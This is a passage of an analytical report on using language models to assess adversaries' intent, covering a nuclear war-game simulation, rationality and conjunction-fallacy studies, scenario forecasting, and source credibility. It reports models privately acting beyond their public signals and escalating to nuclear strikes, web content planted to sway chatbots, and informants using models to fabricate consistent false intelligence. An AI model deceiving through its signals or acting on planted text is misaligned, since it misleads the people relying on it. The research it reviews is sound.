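The most detailed evidence on trained values comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and Beta had a much larger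 army.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and skill. It then forecast the opponent's next move and gave its reasons. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender, through 100 for all-out conventional war, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The error of a forecast is the distance between the scores of the forecast action and the actual one.

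| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual move minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Average miss when the forecast was too low | 172 | 135 | 179 |

On average, GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted less. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Payne reports these averages for the games without deadlines, but the accompanying table gives the same figures for the whole tournament, so it is unclear which games they describe.

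The scoring also obscures much of how the models performed. Every conventional military or diplomatic action scores between 3 and 100, and the nuclear ones score from 125 to 1,000, so a few nuclear turns can dominate the averages. Payne labels a forecast "exact" if it falls within 50 points. Large-scale exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that forecast an exercise would be counted as exact even if the adversary launched an assault. The difference between an exercise and an assault mattered most on State A's border, and these figures can't show how well the models distinguished the two.

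Payne reads some of the errors as projection, meaning that a model assumed its opponent reasoned as it did. The main example is GPT-5.2's assessment of Claude. At low stakes Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but when it chose actions scoring between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either misjudged how others would read it or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this "pure projection". GPT-5.2 favoured consistency and restraint, and its assessment did not include the possibility that Claude was going beyond its signals on purpose.

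In another game, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude relied on nuclear signals because it overestimated their effect. Payne thinks the signals were the start of a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 mistook a plan for an error, while Kent's analysts made the opposite mistake in their 1962 estimate by ruling out a Soviet error. Both judged their adversary by their own idea of sensible conduct.

### The failures under deadlines

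The most damaging forecasts came in games with a deadline. In nine games, the only limit the models knew of was a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended at a fixed deadline, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions scored 78 on average, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its actions averaged 200, and it won six of eight games.

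Claude encountered this change on turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was winning comfortably. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear test (scored 250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (scored 850) and won the game.

Gemini twice underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In one game, it forecast an all-out conventional effort (100), and GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725). In the other, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike (950). The simulation included random accidents that made nuclear actions more extreme than the player intended, and in both games an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice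 into full nuclear war.

In these three failures, Claude and Gemini extrapolated from GPT-5.2's record, which doesn't look like mirror-imaging. Israeli analysts made the same kind of extrapolation after years of Egyptian exercises that had not led to an attack. Claude and Gemini might have forecast better by imagining themselves in GPT-5.2's place. On the last turn of a game it was losing, Claude had announced an action scoring 175 but taken one scoring 850, explaining that its position was "catastrophic". If Claude had assumed that GPT-5.2 would do the same when it was about to lose, its forecast would have been exactly right.

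### How much of this is projection?

The direction of the biases fits Payne's reading, since the restrained model expected restraint and the erratic, aggressive one expected aggression. But the three models also faced different opponents, which alone could produce this pattern. In the games without deadlines, Claude's actions averaged 187 points and Gemini's 183, against 78 for GPT-5.2. If every model had forecast 150 on every turn, GPT-5.2's forecasts would have been about 35 points too low against its two rivals, and their forecasts would have been 72 points too high against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would then appear to expect restraint and Gemini to expect aggression, even though neither had projected its own reasoning onto its opponents.

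A better test would compare how two models forecast the same opponent in similar positions. Another would check whether a model's forecasts change with its own choices, after accounting for the opponent's record. Payne recorded each model's forecasts and choices on every turn and has published the results, so other researchers could try this. They would need to be careful about cause and effect, because a model that expects escalation has a good reason to escalate. Asking the model in a separate conversation what it would do in the opponent's place would be a cleaner test.

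The quoted passages are weaker evidence than they appear. Payne prompted the models to rate how well their opponent reasoned about its own abilities, and GPT-5.2's remark about "poor self-calibration" is partly a response to that prompt. The prompts also described the opposing leaders. Alpha's briefing described Beta's leader as "prone to dramatic gestures", with a "dangerously high" risk tolerance. Playing against Gemini, GPT-5.2 wrote of "dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". This characterisation came almost word for word from the briefing, although Payne says that such characterisations "emerged organically".

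A model that repeats an analyst's assumptions is more worrying for an intelligence service than the projection Payne describes. An analyst who gives a model the agency's standard profile of a foreign leader may get the profile back as a finding, reworded and with reasons attached. The profile's author might have been mirror-imaging, and the model would repeat that error even if it had no outlook of its own.

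The reasons a model states may also not be the ones that produced its forecast. Payne tried to address this by making the models write their assessment before they chose an action, and by passing the assessment on to the next step. Some patterns suggest that the reasoning mattered. For example, Claude described threats against cities as the furthest it would go, and it never went further. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then chose restraint anyway.

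The result is hard to apply to foreign governments because the opponents were also language models. Developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so a model that assumes its opponent resembles it is often partly right. The same assumption is less likely to hold for a foreign president. The sample is also small, as Payne acknowledges, because there were only 21 games and the turns within each game depend on one another. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones. The simulation is good evidence that capable models could describe an opponent perceptively and still badly misjudge its next move, but it is much weaker evidence that mirror-imaging was the reason.

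### Expecting people to calculate

The evidence on whether models assume textbook rationality is better, because researchers can compare a model's forecasts with the choices of thousands of people. A hypothetical case shows why this assumption matters for judging intent. Suppose State A's leader will lose 3 units of value by waiting, while attacking carries an 80% chance of losing 5 units and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss from attacking is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, which is more than 3, so a leader who calculates will wait. But psychologists have found that people facing a probable loss often gamble to avoid any loss. A forecaster who expects the leader to calculate will therefore underestimate the chance of an attack.

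In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They used 9,831 of these problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the option that had the higher expected value. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

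People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value. The correlation was 0.57 for the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, and higher for the stronger models.

Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4o's predictions more accurate, raising their correlation with people's actual choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Even with this reasoning, the model expected far more consistency than people show. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

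A second experiment is closer to intent assessment because it involves inferring motives from actions. Participants ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks, by how strongly each one showed that the chooser wanted a particular item. Earlier research had found that people make these inferences almost as if the chooser were perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to the models. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking.

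Language models and the analysts who would check their work make the same mistake of assuming that an adversary reasons as they do. An analyst who reads a model's explanation of why an adversary moved its troops may find it convincing because the analyst would have made the same inference. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence that the explanation is right, just as America's agreement with Israel in 1973 was weak evidence that Egypt and Syria would not attack.

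The models' predictions probably reflect a mixture of mirror-imaging and textbook rationality, and the experiment can't separate the two. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, so it predicted that other people would do roughly what it did. The models may be no worse than human forecasters. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, and earlier work suggests that people also expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. The gambles also had stated payoffs and probabilities, which foreign leaders are not given, so the results may not apply to their decisions.

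Newer models still seem to maximise expected gains by default, at least in their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason at length do this unless their instructions say otherwise. In one example, a model wrote that the expected values favoured a gamble but declined it because the user wanted it to show fear. An analyst who suspects that a leader is frightened could therefore ask for a forecast that assumes fear, but the forecast may not account for it unless the analyst asks.

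### Cooperation as well as calculation

Games with several players show that textbook rationality can't be the whole explanation. In one standard game, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. As *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) explains, random guesses average 50, so a player who expects random guesses picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0. Most people stop after one or two steps. If their guesses average 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who assumes everyone reasons perfectly picks 0 and loses.

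*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) compiles fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. In the number game, models came closer than people to the textbook answer. In other games, they were more generous than both people and the textbook answer. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo took many of the entries from abstracts and could rarely compare the size of the differences, so the survey is more useful for showing their direction than their size.

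In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and each player earns most by paying nothing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that people's contributions fell over repeated rounds, while language models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the model's size. A player who calculated selfishly would contribute nothing from the start, so the models' steady cooperation looks more like a trained value. It would be dangerous for a model to assume that an adversary who has stopped cooperating shares that value.

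Most of these results describe how models play rather than what they expect of other players. They show mirror-imaging only if a model expects others to behave as it does, and there is some evidence against that. The finding in the title of *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* implies that models distinguish themselves from people. A model that expects people to reason less deeply than it does makes a different assumption from the one Liu and colleagues found, and possibly a more accurate one.

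### Telling one leader from another

Even a model with a good general picture of human behaviour has to adjust it to the particular person. An early study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models that are now several generations old with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

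Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a much newer study, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, though the model they tested, GPT-4o, is almost as old. They repeated three foreign policy experiments with simulated participants, giving the model detailed profiles of the original human volunteers, including their politics, personality and attitude to risk. The simulated participants often responded to a change in the scenario as the humans had on average. The researchers then checked 108 combinations of a task and a personal trait to see whether the trait made people respond more or less strongly. Six combinations showed a clear effect among the humans and eleven among the simulated participants, but none showed the same effect in both.

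An analyst needs to know how a particular president differs from others, and the average person's answers help little with that. GPT-4o's answers varied from profile to profile in ways that did not match the real variation. The CIA's chatbot that simulates foreign leaders may have the same weakness.

In one of the experiments, participants read about a sinking and judged how likely it was that a hostile country had caused it deliberately. Some read that people had died. Human volunteers who read about deaths were more suspicious, whether they decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups that advised a leader. Zhu and colleagues found the same effect in simulated individuals and simulated groups with a leader, but no clear effect in simulated groups of equals.

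In one such group the researchers describe, five simulated advisers discussed a sinking with fatalities. All five began by noting that its cause was uncertain, and raised mechanical failure and accident as possibilities. They repeatedly referred to the phrase "without further information" in their instructions. Most concluded that hostile intent was unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and one declined to give a probability.

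The simulated advisers' reasoning is arguably a better assessment of intent than the humans' was, because accidents kill people too, so deaths are weak evidence that a sinking was deliberate. But it is a worse prediction of what humans would conclude. Suppose one of State A's ships sinks by accident near State B, and State B's analysts ask a model how State A's government will react. If the model reasons like the simulated advisers, it will predict a patient investigation, and the analysts may be unprepared for a government that has already decided who was responsible.

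Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because a 2025 foreign policy benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had placed it among the more restrained models. The benchmark measures which policies models prefer, so it can't show whether they forecast well. But an experimenter could use its ranking of models from restrained to aggressive to test whether trained values affect forecasts. If restrained models also forecast more restraint from the same adversary, projection becomes the more likely explanation.

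### Whose culture?

The evidence on culture is older and less direct. *Mirror Imaging*, a reference page on a personal website, summarises a 2023 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues that put questions from international opinion surveys to a language model. The model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and Western Europe. Asking it to answer as someone from another country shifted its answers but also introduced stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not by itself bring the answers closer to its speakers' opinions.

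If current models behave the same way, an analyst can't get an Iranian view of a crisis by simply asking in Persian, and asking outright for an Iranian view might produce a caricature. Survey answers are also weak evidence of a leader's intent, because they describe the public, and a leader may share few of the public's opinions or ignore them when deciding on war.

The experiments on strategy do little to fill this gap, because Payne's states were fictional and drew on the Cold War, and the gambles that Liu and colleagues used had no political setting. A proper test would ask a model to forecast real decisions by, say, Chinese, Iranian and British officials, with the outcomes hidden. The decisions would have to be too obscure or too recent for the model to have read about. If the model's errors were larger for the Iranian decisions and leaned towards what a British government would have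 done, the training text would be a likely cause.

### The case for asking a model anyway

A human analyst may not do better, and there are good reasons to think a model could help. International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders understand an adversary during a nuclear crisis. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think it offers an unemotional perspective and can help untangle an adversary's several motives, as long as people keep control. A frightened official may see only a threat when State A moves its troops, but a model can list five possible reasons for the move, some of which may be defensive.

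In Payne's simulation, seeing the other side's point of view did not reliably lead Claude to show restraint. In a game against Gemini, both sides had intelligence that the other was about to strike first. Claude wrote that each might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. It had also noted at the start that the intelligence had significant gaps. But in a game against a copy of itself, Claude recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral and then launched a series of nuclear strikes to avoid looking weak by backing down.

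Models also have a practical advantage over the analysts of 1962, because they can read an adversary's speeches, newspapers and military journals in the original language, in quantities no team of people could manage. This makes it easier to notice when a leader's stated goals differ from what the assessor would have guessed. It helps most when the adversary writes candidly for a domestic audience, and much less when the real debate happens in private.

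According to research covered by Scimex, AI cannot experience fear or trust, though both influence human decisions. A calm assessor is useful for deciding what State B should do, but predicting State A's next move may require accounting accurately for panic. The work on gambles suggests that models leave out such emotions by default.

Some advocates would divide the job among several models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an opinion piece from a British defence think tank, outlines a system in which one model would estimate how an adversary perceives events, another would map paths of escalation, and others would look for ways to end the fighting. This could expose a hidden assumption if the models err in different ways, but several copies of one model probably won't. When Zhu and colleagues compared simulated groups with matched human ones on the sinking, the simulated advisers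 disagreed only about half as much, although each had a different profile. That figure is rough because the researchers could code complete answers for only about a quarter of the eligible groups. A leader who heard from such a panel could easily mistake one model's opinion for a consensus.

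## Do language models mistake a coherent story for a likely one?

An assessor can understand an adversary's outlook well and still misjudge how likely the adversary is to act. One reason is that a detailed, consistent account feels probable, as the case against Iraq did in 2002, even though each detail is one more thing that has to be true. Language models can produce such accounts in seconds and in any number.

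### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can never be more probable together than either one is alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens.

In the border case, State B's analysts start with a 0.10 probability that State A will attack. Suppose a language model drafts a fuller account in which State A first stages a border incident as a pretext. The analysts think half of the possible attacks would begin that way. The model then adds that State A's motive is to break up State B's alliance. The analysts think 60% of the attacks that follow a staged incident would have this motive.

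| Account of State A's plans | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | | 0.10 |
| It attacks after staging an incident | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| It attacks after staging an incident, to break up the alliance | 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.03 |

The last account is the most satisfying to read because it explains how and why the attack would start. It is also the least probable, and it leaves out 70% of the danger. An analyst who watched only for a staged incident would be unprepared for half of the possible attacks.

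The 5% probability that State A stages an incident and attacks is easy to confuse with the probability that it attacks if it stages an incident, which is much higher. Suppose State A would stage an incident in 5% of the cases where it plans no attack. The probability of an incident without an attack is then 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability of an attack given an incident is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. A reader who has just finished a gripping scenario may well answer with something close to 53% when asked how likely it is that both the incident and the attack will happen.

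### Forecasters and motives

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The more detailed event was rated more than three times as probable, although it cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

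No individual forecaster broke the rule here, because nobody saw both versions. The people who read about Poland also received a useful hint. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of an invasion, and 0.14% was too low. That would make the result a failure of imagination, which a scenario can help to correct. But this can't explain the result of another test, in which 115 students chose between two statements about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

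In the experiment closest to intent assessment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the killing was given a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman observed that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to the reader unprompted. A good paragraph about a foreign leader's intentions has the same qualities, and a language model can supply a dozen such motives on request.

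### Why a probable sentence may describe an improbable event

Multiplying a language model's probabilities for successive tokens gives a probability for a whole sentence. That probability can differ widely from the model's estimate of how likely the described event is.

"State A will attack" and "State A is going to launch an attack" describe the same event, but a model gives them different probabilities because one wording is more common. Adding words to the end of a text can only lower its probability. This looks like the conjunction rule, but it happens even when the extra words add no claim about the world.

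People also write about the world selectively. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The same selection probably affects writing about war, with far more written about invasions than about military exercises that ended on schedule.

Training a model to answer questions causes a further problem, which Wagner and Abend explain with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In an accurate record of many tosses, 60% of the entries would be "heads". But someone who wants to guess the next toss correctly should always answer "heads". A model trained to give correct answers may therefore put nearly all its probability on that word, and we can then see which answer is best but not how likely it is to be right. Wagner and Abend recommend asking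 the model to state a probability as part of its answer. They accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but at least the model is then answering a question about likelihood.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly sentence probabilities can mislead. The study tested 35 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to answer questions. Each test compared a possible sentence with an impossible one that differed by a single word. In the hardest English set, the possible sentence had an unexpected word ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the impossible one had a word that suited the topic ("by the brake"). Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

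These models may still contain better information than their sentence probabilities suggest. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examined the numbers inside language models as they process a sentence. It reports that one pattern in those numbers, which separates probable from improbable events, correlates very well with people's judgements of how likely an event is. This is evidence that models represent likelihood as something distinct from wording. However, the study compared the models with human judgement, which was itself wrong in Istanbul.

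### What training for reasoning or forecasting changes

When training on checkable problems rewards a model only for being right, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of training made models' confidence less accurate, and that adding a reward for calibration improved it.

A common reward for this purpose uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If attacks follow in 10% of cases like State A's, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, one who says 0% averages 0.10, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. Honest probabilities therefore score best in the long run, whereas marking answers only as right or wrong would favour answering "no attack"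 every time.

Developers can apply this reward to real questions once the outcomes are known, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that doing so improves accuracy and calibration. But each event happens only once, and a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises the outcome. If State A happened to attack, the reward favours whatever argument led the model to forecast a high probability of attack, even if the argument was bad. Training could then make the model better at writing stories in which events look inevitable.

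Forecasting training seems to help language models follow the conjunction rule, but it can leave them inconsistent in other ways. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced a way to test whether a model's forecasts on related questions fit together, for example whether its probability for "A and B" is possible given its probabilities for A and for B. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied these checks to a small model with 8 billion parameters, before and after forecasting training. On the "and" questions, violations fell by 75% on a measure of how much a bettor could profit from the inconsistencies, and by 42% on a statistical measure. Across all the checks, they fell by only 15% and 4%, and the model got worse at making its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

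### Do models still break the rule?

In the most famous test of the conjunction rule, also from Tversky and Kahneman, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate named Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The puzzle and its solution appear in many textbooks, so a correct answer from a language model is weak evidence that it can apply the rule to unfamiliar cases.

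In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered an original version of the puzzle correctly in all 500 attempts. The researchers then wrote an adapted version, which also compared an occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev answered this version incorrectly in all 500 attempts, with an average confidence of about 95%.

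A follow-up test used 30 new scenarios that varied in subject, wording, language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev chose the impossible answer in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Accuracy averaged 52% when the detailed option came second and 40% when it came first, and in two scenarios swapping the order changed accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev makes quick judgements without writing out its reasoning, so these results are more a warning about familiar tests than a guide to how chatbots behave.

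Chatbots do much better on this rule. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 50 conjunction problems to five recent models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and the models broke the rule between 0% and 10% of the time. Writing out reasoning doesn't guarantee success, though. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda puzzle to state outright that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The paper gives the response of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, as an example of how a memorised puzzle can derail the reasoning, but this is a single example from an old model. Recent chatbots probably don't often break the conjunction rule when a question sets the two options side by side or nearly so, but an intelligence assessment usually contains one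 detailed story without the simpler alternative.

### Wording, detail and evidence

Cho and Koshiyama also found errors that matter more for intent assessment. In their main experiment, 16 models estimated the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the matching bad outcome in 60 invented situations, such as exams and business projects. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was above 100% for 14 of the models. It averaged 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

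Cho and Koshiyama call those fourteen models optimistic, but their score can't establish that. It is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the good and bad outcomes doesn't change it. A model that overestimated the probability of every outcome it was asked about would get the same score as an optimistic one. If the models do this, asking "how likely is an attack?" would itself raise the estimate a little. The discrepancy vanished when the text gave the true probability, which suggests the models' arithmetic is sound, but an analyst assessing the risk of an invasion doesn't have that number.

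Adding one sentence changed the estimates substantially. For a new company, the sentence might be that the founder had ten years' experience in the industry, or had never run a startup. Estimates for the favourable and unfavourable versions differed by an average of about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of that difference is reasonable because experience is relevant, but the experiment had no correct answer to compare with, so it can't separate the influence of evidence from that of vividness. To separate them, an experimenter would have to add details that carry no information, such as the colour of State A's trucks, and see whether the estimate of an attack still went up.

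The most worrying result comes from 96 problems in which successive pieces of evidence all pointed the same way, so the estimate should have moved steadily in one direction. The five models reversed direction at rates of 27% to 47%, even though they had almost mastered the conjunction rule. Some of the reversals may be random variation between runs, and the rates don't show how large they were. The result still matters because warning of an attack mostly involves adding up weak clues.

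Splitting an outcome into parts can also inflate its estimated probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' probabilities for "A or B" with the sum of their separate probabilities for A and B, where only one could be true. The two should be equal, but the probability for "A or B" was lower than the sum by about 14 points for Jev and 4 points for the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The test involved sorting items into categories, which is quite different from forecasting. If forecasts behave the same way, an analyst who asks separately about an attack in the north, an attack in the south and an attack by sea, and adds the answers, will get a higher total than one who asks a single question about any attack.

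### Does writing the scenario change the forecast?

Some evidence suggests that storytelling can improve a model's predictions. In 2024 the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham asked ChatGPT to predict events that had happened after its training data ended. For some questions, such as who would win the main acting Oscars, it did better when they asked for a story set in the future in which characters looked back on the event than when they asked directly. One possible explanation is that its training discouraged direct predictions, and asking for fiction avoided this restriction.

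A model asked to forecast by writing a story must choose whether the event happened, which makes a probability such as 10% hard to express. One such prompt, used in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), asks for a short film script set the day after the event. Two famous forecasters discuss whether it happened and recall the probability their models gave, which has to fit the ending. The prompt also says that these models are never wrong, even about war. A more balanced prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks the model to imagine chains of events that lead to the outcome and others that prevent it.

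The "synthetic foresight" argument, from the study of nuclear crises, is that generated scenarios blur the difference between exploring what could happen and predicting what will. On this account, planners who see the same catastrophe simulated many times start to treat it as normal. An ambiguous act, such as a convoy moving at night, is given a hostile purpose because the plot requires one. Both sides then react to their own simulations, and each takes the other's reaction as proof of hostile intent.

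The supporting scenarios are fictional, and language models helped to write them. In one, set in 2028, an American system reports an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but the admiral disperses aircraft anyway. A Chinese system gives a 91% probability that this is preparation for an American attack. China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American system raises its estimate to 95%.

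This scenario is a coherent story in which each step causes the next, so the conjunction rule applies to it too. The system has to give a high estimate on ambiguous evidence, the admiral has to overrule the doubters, the United States has to disperse its aircraft, and China has to misread the move and then mobilise in response. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 17%. The scenario shows that such a spiral is possible, but a reader who concludes from it that one is likely has made the mistake the argument warns about.

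The evidence for the argument's first step is mixed. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Gemini predicted more escalation than its opponents chose, but GPT-5.2 predicted less. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the simulated advisers judged that the sinking was unlikely to have a hostile cause. So models don't generally read hostility into ambiguous acts. The argument also includes a real example, Iran's 2025 strike on an American base in Qatar, which Iran planned so as to avoid casualties. The claim that a model might have classed the strike as simple aggression is a guess, and it would be hard to test on current models because they have probably read how the episode ended.

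An analyst who asks for scenarios about State A will probably get mostly scenarios in which something happens. An attack is easy to narrate because it follows from a plan. A planned attack can fail to happen for many reasons, such as a nervous ally, bad weather, a sick general or a change of mind, but each is unlikely on its own and rather dull. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes that come from a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. The historical record would strengthen this tendency in a model, because less is written about crises that fizzled out.

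A fairly cheap experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers would give a model the border file and ask for the probability of an attack. In fresh conversations, they would first have it write an attack scenario, an exercise scenario, or an unrelated text of the same length. Writing a scenario adds no evidence, so the estimate should stay near 10% in every condition. If it rose to 25% after the attack scenario, the model would be treating its own story as evidence. Researchers could then show the model's answers to analysts to test whether the inflated estimate raises theirs.

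### When the adversary writes the story

An adversary can also plant a false story, and its coherence is then no protection, because a competent deceiver will make the pieces fit. The assessment should depend on where each piece of information came from and whether its source could have known it.

Models give some weight to the source of a claim. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared how far a new sentence moved a model's estimate when the prompt introduced it as something "you learned" and when it began "Someone said that". The sentences were about everyday scenes. In all fifteen model setups, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In thirteen of them, the "someone said" wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. There is no agreed figure for how much an anonymous remark should count, but this discount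 looks small for a setting where "someone" may work for the other side. In several setups, the "someone said" wording also made models more likely to move their estimates in the wrong direction.

Relevance seems to influence models more than credibility does. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues found that, on disputed questions, the web pages that swayed models most were those that closely matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. Jhang summarises newer work with similar findings. In one 2026 study, models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. In another, models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed once the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

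Repetition can have a large effect. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if State A plans to attack as if it doesn't. One such report should raise the probability of attack from 10% to about 18%. If the same report appears on five websites and a model counts each copy as independent, the probability rises to about 78%, although the copies add no new evidence.

The Pravda network appears to operate on this principle, at least in how much it publishes. Its websites republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages, producing millions of articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network about a third of the time. Some researchers concluded that Russia was deliberately "grooming" language models by filling the web with text for them to absorb.

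Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references appeared mostly where reputable sources had published little on the subject, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in coverage rather than successful manipulation. The difference between the two studies' results is due at least partly to their methods. NewsGuard included leading questions and questions that imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, which draw out more false claims than ordinary users would see. Neither study could show that the network had affected what models learned in training, because the chatbots may have found the sites by searching the web.

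For most users, the second study is more reassuring and probably more representative. It is less reassuring for intelligence analysts, because reputable sources often have little to publish about a foreign leader's plans, and an adversary's own websites may then be the closest match to the question.

Planted stories can also enter secret reporting. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, warns that informants who have lost their access, or never had any, can use language models to invent intelligence. An informant could give a model colleagues' names, the structure of a ministry and past reports, and have it write plausible new ones. Mulligan doesn't document any cases, but the method requires only a laptop and a freely available model. Keeping a false story consistent over many meetings used to take a rare talent like Curveball's. A fabricator can now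 also ask a model to look for weak points in the story, and revise the story until the model finds none. A similar model at the agency would then be a poor judge of whether the story is true.

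## Do language models settle on an explanation too early?

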